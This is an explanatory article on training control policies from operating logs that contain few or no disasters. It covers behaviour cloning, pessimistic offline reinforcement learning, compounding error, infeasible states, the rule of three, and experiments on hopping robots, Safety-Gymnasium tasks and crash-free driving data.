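# Learning from operating logs that contain almost no disasters

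## Why logs contain so few disasters and what a learner can infer from them

An operating log records what a machine's sensors measured and what its operator, a person or an automatic controller, did at each moment. Cars, intensive-care wards, power plants and robot arms produce such logs in large quantities, and engineers use them to train software that takes over some of the operator's decisions. This is useful because an untrained program doesn't have to practise on a patient or a boiler. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does.

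These logs contain very few crashes, avoidable deaths, explosions or dropped loads. A deployed policy will eventually come close to one, and nothing in its training data will have shown what happens next. It might avoid the unfamiliar situation or continue into it as if it were routine. Its response depends on the learning method and, less obviously, on why the disasters are missing from the logs.

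### Four ways for a disaster to go missing

Some disasters are missing from logs because they are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, reports 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a log of one million miles has about a 99% chance of containing no deaths. Such a log is still a fair sample of ordinary driving, and a long enough log of the same kind would include some deaths.

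More data of the same kind helps much less when the operator is competent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to play the video game Super Mario Bros. from the recorded play of a near-optimal planning algorithm. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The trained program often got stuck against obstacles, because no recording showed how to get unstuck. Further recordings of the planner did not improve the program's performance, since they also lacked situations close to trouble and the actions that lead out of them.

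Other logs record the approach to a disaster but not how it would have ended. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of driverless cars nearly always test them with a trained person behind the wheel, who takes control when a failure is impending. This is an *intervention*, a human or automatic takeover that stops a dangerous course before anyone can record its outcome. Developers can later estimate what the car would have done if left alone, but the raw log contains only the dangerous approach and the harmless result.

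People also delete some of the failures they record. A person who steers a robot arm by remote control to produce training examples might drop a glass, delete the take and start again. Suppose this person lifts wet glasses by the rim 100 times, drops 40 of them and keeps only the other 60 takes. The log then contains 60 successes and no sign that any takes were deleted. The success rate computed from it is 100%, although the grasp worked only 60% of the time.

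Real logs usually mix these causes. A fleet of test cars has skilled safety drivers, rare accidents and takeovers, and the person who trains a policy on its data may not know which of them explains why a given kind of situation is missing from the log.

### Copying the operator, or trying to do better

One of the two main ways to turn a fixed log into a policy is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes this as ordinary supervised prediction, where the input is what the expert observed, the correct answer is what the expert did, and training reduces the difference between that answer and the policy's output. Training doesn't use outcomes, so if the log contained a crash, cloning would treat the steering that led to it as correct.

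*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a log in which each step carries a reward, a number for how well things are going. It looks for the policy with the highest total reward, using only the log and no new trials. Optimizing for reward allows the method to improve on the operator, for instance by joining the good first half of one run to the good second half of another, but also requires it to estimate the value of actions that nobody took.

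The reliability of such estimates depends on the *support* of the data, meaning the situations and actions that the log contains. For example, a boiler log might only cover valve positions between 40% and 60%. If efficiency rises across that range, a fitted curve may keep rising towards 100%, where no operator has ever set the valve. A method that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose estimates are too high, and outside the support the log has no data to correct them.

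The usual safeguard is *pessimism*, a design rule that assigns low value to actions whose consequences the log does not show. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of mathematical guarantees for such methods, describes the learner's coverage as inherited, because the learner cannot add to what the earlier operator explored and has to protect itself against the gaps. The concentrability coefficient measures these gaps and is large when the log rarely includes the states that the desired policy would visit. When it is infinite, no amount of data guarantees an improvement without further assumptions. Under suitable assumptions, pessimism provably keeps a learner to the states and actions its data covers.

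Pessimism, however, penalizes a lack of data, whether or not there is danger. A harmless novelty gets the same penalty as a lethal one. If safety drivers have interrupted the same approach to a crash a thousand times, that approach is familiar from the logs and gets no penalty for unfamiliarity.

### Compounding error

Even a policy that only copies the operator can end up in situations that its data doesn't cover. The log contains the situations that the operator's actions led to, while a trained policy acting for itself meets the situations that its own actions lead to. This difference is called *distribution shift*, and it grows as the policy's errors compound. For example, a small steering error puts a car slightly off the line that the expert always drove. The policy has seen few examples from that position, so its next action is a little worse, and the car drifts further.

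*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage from a policy's errors. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty of at most one unit, and the policy errs with probability e per step in the situations the expert visited. If every error added one unit and had no further effect, the expected extra penalty would be eT. When errors also change the situations that follow, it can grow like eT².

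If e = 0.001 and T = 100, the first formula gives 0.1 bad steps per run, or one in every ten runs, and the second gives 10 per run. About one run in ten will contain an error, on average about halfway through. If that error is irreversible and every later step counts as bad, it leads to about 50 bad steps, so the average over all runs is about 5. That is half the second formula's bound and roughly fifty times what someone would expect after testing the policy only on the expert's own recordings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the same intuition, that the quadratic growth reflects a learner that cannot get back on track after a mistake.

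Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning can do better than the bound suggests. The copy's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T when the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every time step, the learner's policy class includes the expert's policy, and training uses logarithmic loss as its error measure. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert.

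Imitation is less reliable for machines that move, because steering angles and motor torques are continuous quantities that a copy never matches exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, as long as the learned policy is of a simple, smooth kind. They consider two machines that look the same in the expert's recordings. Each has its own expert, whose corrections steady that machine but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which machine it has, so any policy that copies the expert closely risks applying the wrong corrections. The result covers every method that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning. In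 a simulation based on these machines, doing nothing or feeding in random noise eventually worked better than every learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning avoids the problem when the expert's recordings are spread out enough to cover the surroundings of the ideal path as well as the path itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two changes, exploring during data collection and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. A very consistent operator, whose runs all look alike, produces logs with little spread.

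### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The best-known answer to compounding error is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced with the Mario experiment. First, a policy learns to copy a recording of the expert performing the task. That policy then runs by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached, including those its mistakes led to, with the right action. A new policy trains on these labelled situations together with the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. After some rounds, the data cover the situations the learner actually reaches.

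The other test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. A learner that cloned a human player did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

DAgger's guarantee is weaker for mistakes that are hard to undo, which matters a good deal for disasters. The extra loss grows roughly like ueT, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Foster and colleagues call u the recoverability parameter. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, and the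 bound returns to eT², so DAgger's advantage is no longer assured.

The method depends on letting a half-trained policy get into dangerous situations. When the kart fell, the game put it back in the middle of the track. A road vehicle needs a simulator or a safety driver to make such mistakes safe, and with a safety driver the log again stops before the crash.

### States that are already lost

Some mistakes become impossible to undo well before anything visible goes wrong. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), whose brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 400/16). If the car is 20 metres from a wall with no room to swerve, a collision is already unavoidable, although it hasn't hit anything yet. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about 1.4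 seconds later at nearly 9 metres per second.

This is an *infeasible state*, in which no limit is broken yet but no available action can prevent a violation. The last chance to stop came 5 metres earlier, or a quarter of a second at that speed. A log that ends at the 20-metre mark records this state as safe.

If an engineer trains a detector on such logs and labels each moment "collision" or "no collision", every moment gets "no collision", including those when a collision has become unavoidable. Even if the log contained a few impacts, these labels would teach the detector that danger begins at the surface of the wall. It actually begins 25 metres out at this speed, about 6 metres out at half the speed, and 100 metres out at double. Moment-by-moment labels don't capture this boundary because it depends on what follows from each state, which an interrupted log leaves out.

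Suppose that a safety driver always takes over at 30 metres and that the developers file the human's braking separately. The remaining data show a car that drove at a wall at full speed, down to 30 metres, and came to no harm. A policy cloned from these data would hold its speed to that point. It would then have 5 metres left in which to start braking, and no example of braking to learn from. DAgger-style expert labels help if they arrive early enough, but at 20 metres the correct label, "brake", comes too late to prevent a crash.

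### What a clean record can establish

A log without disasters is evidence that disasters are uncommon, and the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on their rate. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials with no events, one can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 runs without a disaster, the limit is about 3 in 10,000.

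Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that such cars kill no more often than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers.

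The smaller distance is now within reach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies along the way, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo also reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It calls this a 95% reduction, which implies that about three such crashes did happen.

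The rule of three assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Training a new policy on the log breaks that assumption, because the new policy will visit different situations. The rule bounds only the accident rate of whoever produced the log, with their habits and their safety driver. Deleted recordings make the rule unreliable even for that operator. In the wet-glasses example, 60 clean grasps out of 60 suggest a failure rate below 5%, but the person dropped 40% of the glasses.

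### The curse of rarity

Even when a log contains a few disasters, a model trained on it may learn very little from them. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call this the curse of rarity and attribute it to how neural networks learn. In a 2022 version of the paper, they noted that it also arises in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

A network is trained in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of samples, computes from each one a direction in which to move the network's parameters, and moves them along the average. That average estimates the gradient, the direction of fastest improvement. Liu and Feng compare two ways of computing this estimate from the same batch. One uses every sample, while the other sets the contributions of ordinary samples to zero and keeps only those of safety-critical samples. If the ordinary contributions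 cancel out in the long run, both estimates are right on average.

The first estimate is far noisier than the second. The contributions of ordinary samples do not quite cancel within a single batch, and there are so many of them that the remainder can swamp the few informative samples. According to the paper's theorem, if one sample in 10ʳ is critical, the variance of the first estimate is at least 10ʳ times that of the second. When one sample in a million is critical, the first estimate therefore needs at least a million times more data to match the variance of the second, because averaging reduces variance only in proportion to the number of samples.

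The proof assumes that an ordinary sample changes the parameters about as much as a critical one. This is plausible early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, but less so once the network handles ordinary cases well and they barely change the parameters. The factor of a million therefore best describes the start of training. The practical difficulty does not depend on the exact factor. Liu and Feng report that standard techniques for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, while the ratios in safety-critical perception for driving often exceed a million to one. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer of the critical events they could learn from.

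One remedy that follows directly from the theorem is to find the critical samples and train only on those. Liu and Feng did this in earlier work on software that controls the surrounding traffic in tests of driverless cars, and it greatly reduced the noise. Another remedy is to look for more critical samples, for example by running driving software in the background while a person drives and keeping the moments when the software would have acted differently from the driver. Both remedies require some critical events in the data, because filtering a log that has none leaves nothing to train on.

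### Caution or ignorance

This leaves two rival expectations about a policy that has never seen a disaster.

One view, *implicit caution*, is that a learner can avoid disasters without any notion of a crash. Skilled operators keep well away from trouble, so a policy that copies them should too, and a pessimistic policy should avoid whatever they never tried. A car that has learned to start braking 60 metres from every wall will never learn that 25 metres was the limit, but it doesn't need to know that to stop safely. On this view, the empty regions of the log are informative because thousands of competent operators could have gone there and did not.

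The other is *ignorance of danger*. A neural network produces an output for every input, even an unfamiliar one, and unless its designers add a check, nothing marks that output as a guess. When compounding errors carry the policy into situations its data don't cover, it continues to act as if it were in a safe one. An interrupted log can have the same result without any drift, because it records the approach to danger but not the reason to avoid it.

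If a policy learns implicit caution from clean logs, it should keep its distance from dangerous states, and adding recorded failures to the log should change little. If it remains ignorant of danger, it should behave near a disaster much as it does elsewhere, and adding even a modest number of failures, from any source, should change its behaviour a great deal.

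## Two experiments on learners that never saw an unsafe state

Two studies tested these expectations on simulated robots, using logs without unsafe moments, and reached nearly opposite results. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that some policies avoided dangers that their data never showed. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deleted the violations from the logs of 17 tasks in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* and trained six existing methods on the rest. Each method broke the safety limit on at least 14 tasks.

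### A hopping robot with the wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies, nearly all by offline reinforcement learning. Many of them controlled the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. The true reward at each step is one point for staying upright, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot drops too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast.

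Besides the true rewards, the researchers used three kinds of wrong ones: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Whenever they used wrong rewards, they also deleted the steps in which the robot fell, which left the learner with runs of various lengths that stopped without showing a fall.

The table gives the average number of steps before the hopper fell, for a log from a half-trained controller and a log of random movements. ATAC, a strongly pessimistic learning method, trains the policy against value estimates about as unfavourable to that policy as the log allows.

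| | Log of a half-trained controller | Log of random movements |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 457 | 22 |
| Behaviour cloning | 541 | 93 |
| ATAC, true rewards, falls kept | 808 | 79 |
| ATAC, true rewards, falls deleted | 840 | 567 |
| ATAC, zero rewards | 1,000 | 714 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 999 | 553 |
| ATAC, reversed rewards | 998 | 959 |

The policy cloned from the half-trained controller fell almost as early as the controller did. ATAC kept the robot up for almost the whole run, even when it was penalized for every step upright. When trained on random movements that ended in a fall after 22 steps, it also learned to stay up for 959 steps.

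### Why the robot stayed up

Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world. A robot has to reach a key, worth +1, without touching lava, worth −1. Each recording ended if the robot touched lava and otherwise ran for the full length of the episode. A robot that reached the key could stay on it forever. The learning algorithm, PEVI, starts by giving everything the lowest possible value. It also subtracts a penalty for each action in each state, and this penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of times that state and action appear together in the log.

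When a recording stops early, only that lowest value follows its last step, and the calculation carries it back to the earlier steps. Actions that lead into long recordings therefore get the highest values, and the longest recordings were those that reached the key. PEVI learned the same policy from all three kinds of wrong reward, and that policy reached the key, while a cloned policy failed.

The general result concerns any learner that is pessimistic enough. Let c equal 1 for a state and action that the log does not contain, and 0 for one that it does. Such a learner approximately solves this problem:

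maximise the total discounted reward given in the log, provided that the expected total of c is 0.

That condition follows from the low values outside the support, though no programmer wrote it into the algorithms. Li and colleagues call it the survival instinct. It covers the whole future as well as the next action, so even an action that the operator took many times can violate it if that action leads to a state where the records stop. Cloning has no such condition. Each action it copies is in the log, but a sequence of them can still lead outside the data. Li and colleagues say that cloning stays in the support only under stronger assumptions, for example if no recording was cut short.

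If the log contains only safe states, and some safe policy never leaves the states and actions in the log, then the learned policy will with high probability visit only safe states, regardless of the rewards.

Engineers can meet the first condition even if the operator was careless, by deleting the unsafe states from the log afterwards. The second condition is harder to check, and some logs don't meet it, although Li and colleagues call it mild. For example, if every recording of a stretch of road ends in a takeover, every course of action there leads out of the data, and a pessimistic learner can only delay leaving it.

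### Where the effect disappeared

The hopper moved forward on zero rewards, rather than just staying upright, because the runs that lasted longest in the half-trained controller's log also went furthest. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias, meaning that the policies that can stay within the log happen to be good ones. Early stopping often produces such a bias because it shortens the bad runs.

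The bias was weaker in the "medium-replay" log, which mixes the behaviour of many policies and so contains many ways to remain upright. PSPI, another strongly pessimistic method, kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps when trained on this log with zero rewards. But it learned little else, scoring 32 on a scale where 100 is expert level, compared with 101 when trained with the true rewards.

A third robot, the halfcheetah, is a runner whose recordings all last exactly 1,000 steps, however badly it moves, so pessimism has no early endings to propagate back to earlier steps. On most of these logs, policies trained on wrong rewards did no better than cloned ones. Only the expert's log gave good results whichever reward was used, because staying close to an expert's data means running like an expert. This suggests a limit for safety, because a hazard that never ends a recording early doesn't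 affect the recordings' lengths.

The learning method mattered too. CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log, kept a two-legged walker upright for 991 steps with the true rewards but for only 105 with zero rewards.

### Driving around hazards

The test closest to the original question used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for useful work and incurs a cost when it enters a hazard, hits an obstacle or breaks another rule. Li and colleagues took 16 logs of two robots, a simple point-shaped one and a car, pressing buttons, reaching goals, pushing boxes or driving in circles. They removed every step that incurred a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with the true rewards and no other information about safety.

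ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, including one exactly at the limit, and PSPI did so on 6. For comparison, the researchers picked the best specialised safety method for each task. Those methods had learned from the full logs, including violations, and stayed within the limit on 7 tasks. On the four circle tasks, both ATAC and PSPI had costs of about two to six times the limit. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

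The designers also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each task. They tested four settings in the simulator and kept a safe one if there was one. For ATAC, the chosen setting ranged from 0.1 to 100. The policies never trained on a violation, but the designers discarded some after seeing them commit violations in the simulator. An engineer who has only a log of a real machine can't choose a setting this way without risking the accidents that the log lacks.

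### How to recognise a state that is already lost

Xue and colleagues start from infeasible states, such as when the car needs 25 metres to stop but is only 20 metres from a wall. Their own example is a moving robot that someone halts just before it hits an obstacle.

The formal definition uses a function h(s) that is positive if state s violates the safety rule and zero or negative if it does not. For each policy, one looks at the largest value of h that it will ever meet when it starts from s. The lowest such value that any policy can achieve is

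V(s) = min over policies of (max over time of h).

If V(s) is zero or less, some policy can keep the system safe forever, and s belongs to the *feasible set*. In an infeasible state, h(s) is still zero or less, but V(s) is positive.

No one can try every policy, so algorithms compute V step by step. They estimate the danger Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, which leads to the next state s′, by repeating the update

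Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The minimum reflects the assumption that the system will take the least dangerous action available in the next state. The maximum makes a violation count whether it happens now or later.

Suppose that h is −1 in safe states and +1 in violations, and that γ is 0.9. A safe state from which every action leads straight to a violation has the value −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. A safe state from which every action leads to that one has the value −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. In general, the value k steps before an unavoidable violation is 2 × 0.9ᵏ − 1, which is positive up to six steps before and negative from the seventh. With γ = 0.99 it stays positive up to 68 steps before, so recognizing a slow disaster early requires a discount factor very close to 1. If even one action leads to lasting safety,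 the minimum over actions is −1, and the state's value is also −1.

In a log without violations, h is −1 everywhere. The update then gives −0.1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1 for every state and action, so a car that can no longer stop gets the same value as a parked one.

### Methods that depend on violations

Xue and colleagues tested this on methods for *offline safe reinforcement learning*, which learn from logs that record both a reward and a cost for each step. Some of these methods, such as the recent CCAC, learn a value function for future costs, deliberately set it high where data are sparse, and steer the policy away from high values. Others copy recorded actions but give more weight to those with high estimated reward and low estimated danger.

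FISOR belongs to the second group. It uses the update above to sort states into feasible and infeasible ones, then aims for high reward in the feasible states and the fewest violations in the infeasible ones. LSPC trains a generator of safe actions, then searches its outputs for rewarding ones. CAPS prepares several candidate actions and, at run time, picks a rewarding one whose estimated cost is within the limit.

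All three need recorded violations to tell a dangerous state from a safe one. If every state in the log counts as feasible, FISOR's rule reduces to seeking reward everywhere.

The 17 tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium. In 12 of them a point robot or a car had to find its way among hazards, and in the other five a walking, running or swimming robot had to stay below a speed limit. Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the logs and trained each method with and without their addition, PROCO. In this table a cost of 1 is the safety limit, and a reward of 0 is the worst return in the log and 1 the best.

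| Method | Safe tasks, of 17 | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

On its own, FISOR did more than twice as much damage as plain cloning. A cloned policy roughly imitates the operator, while FISOR optimizes for reward using a danger estimate that is the same everywhere. In many of these tasks, the reward lies close to the danger. In the speed-limit tasks, for example, moving faster earns more reward until it becomes a violation.

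### Writing the missing violations

PROCO supplies examples of violations that are missing from the logs. It first gives a language model a description of the safety rule and the robot's sensors, and the model writes a short program that marks states as safe or unsafe. PROCO prompts the model to be somewhat more cautious than the rule requires, so that near-violations also count as unsafe.

Xue and colleagues test the program on the safe log and on 100 real unsafe samples kept for this purpose. It must flag all of the unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe log as unsafe. If it fails, the language model receives the figures and tries again, up to ten times.

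In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program set its threshold at exactly 0.3 metres and marked only 2% of the safe log. The second used 0.6 metres and marked 40%, and the third used 0.45 metres. The walking robot had a speed limit of 2.34. A threshold 5% below that limit caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, apparently because the sensors report the speed at the end of a step and the robot may have gone faster during it. The final program used a 15% margin.

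PROCO also uses the same safe log to train a world model, a simulator that predicts the next state. Starting from recorded states, it simulates the policy's actions with some random noise and keeps the branches that contain a violation. Five neural networks make the predictions, and a state counts as unsafe if any of them predicts an unsafe outcome. The feasibility update runs on the log and the simulated branches together, so recorded states that can lead to a violation are also rated as dangerous. The policy still learns its actions only from the log.

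The simulated branches are one step long. The simulator's errors build up over longer branches, and with five-step branches the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41, almost entirely in the tasks with hazards to steer around. A single step can be enough because the cautious program has already moved the edge of the danger zone outwards, to where the log has data. The average cost was 1.51 without the request for caution and 1.27 without the simulator.

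Much of PROCO's information about danger therefore comes from a written rule with a safety margin. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert could write the program instead. They also note that the method cannot work if the sensors don't measure the quantities the rule uses, and that it doesn't yet work with camera images.

The checks also matter. When Xue and colleagues accepted the language model's first program without testing it on the unsafe samples or the safe log, the average cost was 1.45. So PROCO's best results depend on a few real violations, even though the policy never learned from them directly.

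As safety improved, FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. On nine of the 17 tasks it was 0.10 or less, close to the worst return in the log. Part of the safety improvement may come from inactivity, since a robot that hardly moves rarely runs into anything. The trade-off was milder on other tasks. On the speed-limit task for a four-legged robot, FISOR with PROCO had no violations and still earned 0.52.

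### Two definitions of safe

The two papers disagree partly because they set different cost limits. In these tasks a robot incurs roughly one unit of cost for each unsafe step. Li and colleagues allowed 34.29 units per run, a figure that combines the benchmark's three limits of 20, 40 and 80. Xue and colleagues divided costs by 10, which apparently puts their limit at 10 units.

The two papers share 12 tasks, and their published figures can be put on the same scale. With a cost limit of 10 units, ATAC and PSPI would have passed none of the 12, since the lowest cost either achieved was about 17. With a limit of 34.29, cloning in Xue and colleagues' tests would have passed 5 tasks, and FISOR would have passed 1.

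The average cost per run over those 12 tasks was about 36 units for ATAC, 37 for PSPI, 42 for cloning, 118 for FISOR and 8 for FISOR with PROCO. This comparison is rough, because the groups prepared their logs separately and tuned their methods differently. The small gap between ATAC and cloning means little, but the gap between ATAC and FISOR is probably too large for these differences to explain.

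On this evidence, pessimism prevented the reckless behaviour seen with FISOR but left the robots hardly safer than copying did. This result is much weaker than the one for the hopper, and one likely reason is that a hazard in Safety-Gymnasium does not end the run. The robot incurs a cost and drives on, so deleting the unsafe steps leaves a short gap in the recording, which resumes on the other side of the hazard.

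Neither limit would be strict enough for a real catastrophe. A "safe" policy in Xue and colleagues' table may still spend ten steps of an average run in violation. That is acceptable when a simulated robot brushes past a hazard, but not when each violation is a death.

### Different learning methods

Xue and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI, the two methods with the strongest survival instinct. FISOR and CAPS both build on IQL, which estimates the value of recorded actions only. Li and colleagues proved their result for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not for IQL or CQL.

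Their own experiments suggest that this matters. When they kept the true rewards and deleted only the recorded falls, ATAC and PSPI mostly did as well as before, but IQL and CQL did much worse. A walker trained with IQL on a half-trained controller's log stayed up for 517 steps instead of 930, and one trained with CQL stayed up for 130 instead of 991. Li and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without recorded endings. IQL and CQL belong to the family of methods that failed in Xue and colleagues' tests.

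But being pessimistic in some way is not enough to make a learner safe either. CCAC, which makes deliberately pessimistic estimates, was safe on only 3 of the 17 tasks, and CPQ, an older method that is pessimistic about both reward and cost, was safe on 1. Li and colleagues' proof covers neither method.

### What comes after the end of a record

A learner has to assign some value to what follows the last step of a recording, and that value can determine which action it chooses. Suppose a robot has two choices. "Fast" earns 1 and leads to a state where every record stops. "Slow" earns 0 and leads to states where the records continue safely, also earning 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward counts for nine tenths as much if it comes one step later. If rewards can't fall below −1, the worst possible future is −1 at every step forever, which has a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10.

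If the unknown future is valued at −10, fast is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so the policy chooses slow, which is worth 0. It chooses fast if the unknown future is valued at 0, because fast is then worth 1. The log is identical in both cases, and the policy switches from slow to fast when the assumed value rises above about −1.1.

For ATAC and PSPI, Li and colleagues set a discount factor of 0.99 on the hopper and allowed values as low as −200, although no future under zero or random rewards can be worth less than 0. With reversed rewards, this limit was lower still if the lowest reward was below −1, so it was always at least twice as bad as the worst possible future. The end of a record could therefore always count as worse than any continuation, which is why the hopper stayed up even when doing so reduced its reward. FISOR's estimate of danger, by contrast, is trained on data that contain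 only the value −1, so it will tend to give an unknown future the same value as a safe one.

When ATAC trained on the log of random movements with the true rewards, deleting the recorded falls lengthened its runs from 79 steps to 567. Li and colleagues point out that a policy can stay within the data by falling if the data include falls. Training also normally counts the future after a recorded ending as 0, so a pessimistic learner may rate a familiar fall above an unfamiliar step that could be worth −200. Deleting the falls removes that option, which may explain the longer runs.

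Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, trained policies on FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice. Training never included a visit to a hole, so the estimated values of the unsafe moves stayed at 0. Ordinary Q-learning, which assumes the highest-valued action will follow each step, overvalued the squares next to the holes.

Lim and colleagues' remedy lowers a policy's value more the further the policy departs from a safe operator's choices, which reduced the values near the holes. On another toy task, balancing a pole on a cart, the remedy became too cautious and performed poorly when the learner had only an imperfect copy of that operator.

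Even a very low value for the unknown can fail if the dangerous course yields high rewards for long enough. If fast yields a reward of 1 at each of seven steps before the records stop, its value with a floor of −10 is 10 − 20 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.4, which is again higher than the value of slow. Li and colleagues' theorem avoids this by assuming that the learner is sufficiently pessimistic. The pessimism needed depends on how much reward the dangerous course yields, which someone choosing a setting from the log alone may not know.

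The data also needs to show why each recording stopped. In 15 tasks with a robot arm, Li and colleagues ended each recording when the arm reached its goal and marked that ending as a success, so the learner could treat the recording as if it had unlimited length. In the original simulator, recordings last 500 steps whether the arm succeeds or fails, and the bias in favour of good behaviour generally disappears. Similarly, a plant log that stops because a shift is over looks the same as one that stops because of an emergency, unless someone has marked the difference.

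### Putting real failures back

If a policy has already learned implicit caution, adding recorded failures to its training data should help little. Xue and colleagues tested this with FISOR by returning 10% of the benchmark's unsafe data to the logs. Its average cost fell from 10.70 to about 7, regardless of which violations they returned. We would expect a drop this large if FISOR had not learned caution from the safe logs, but the cost was still about seven times the limit.

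With PROCO, the average cost on the same logs was about 0.75. FISOR did well enough without PROCO only when all the unsafe data had been restored. PROCO was then optional, and adding it increased safety but reduced reward.

How a learner uses failures may also matter. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot carrying a laser scanner to reach goals in cluttered rooms. They had 200,000 recorded steps, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. In simulation, a policy cloned from the successful runs collided in 13.1% of trials, and one trained by IQL on the same runs collided in 12.3%. Adding the collision runs to all parts of IQL's training raised the rate to 14.8%.

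The best result, 10.9%, came from using the collisions only to estimate values and training the policy to copy actions only from successful runs. IQL gives better actions more weight but never gives a recorded action zero weight, so a policy trained on the mixed log also learns some of the steering that caused the crashes. The differences are small compared with the variation between repeated trainings, and in the most difficult room even the best policy collided in a quarter of its trials.

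## Driving policies trained on crash-free driving

Li and colleagues and Xue and colleagues deliberately deleted the violations from their logs. Real logs used to develop driverless cars have the same gap because skilled drivers produced them. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes how Waymo trained a policy to imitate about 30 million examples of human driving, roughly 60 days' worth, none of which included a collision. In simulation, the policy stopped at red lights and stop signs and kept to its lane. On a narrow street with a car parked at the side, it got stuck behind the car or drove into it.

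The parked car was in the network's input the whole time, so poor perception doesn't explain the failure. A separate perception system had already turned the sensor data into overhead images in which each pixel covered 20 centimetres and every other road user appeared as a box. The network used these images to predict the self-driving car's position at ten moments over the next two seconds, and a controller converted that path into steering and braking.

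Bansal and colleagues wrote that because their log contained no real collisions, "the idea of avoiding collisions is implicit and will not generalize well". This directly contradicts the view that caution learned implicitly from crash-free logs will generalize, and their team had far more data than was used in the robot experiments.

They also describe how a network can learn simply to continue the car's own recent movements, because the input included the past eight seconds of them. For example, it might stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. This is nearly always right on the log, since the human had already begun to brake, but a policy driving by itself would never start braking. The team therefore hid the past movements in half of the training examples.

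### Inventing the missing mistakes

Because the scenes were drawings, Bansal and colleagues could redraw them. They kept the start and end of a stretch of recorded driving fixed, moved the midpoint (the car's current position) by a random distance of up to 0.5 metres along each axis, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees in either direction. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the start, the new midpoint and the end, and threw away curves too sharp to drive.

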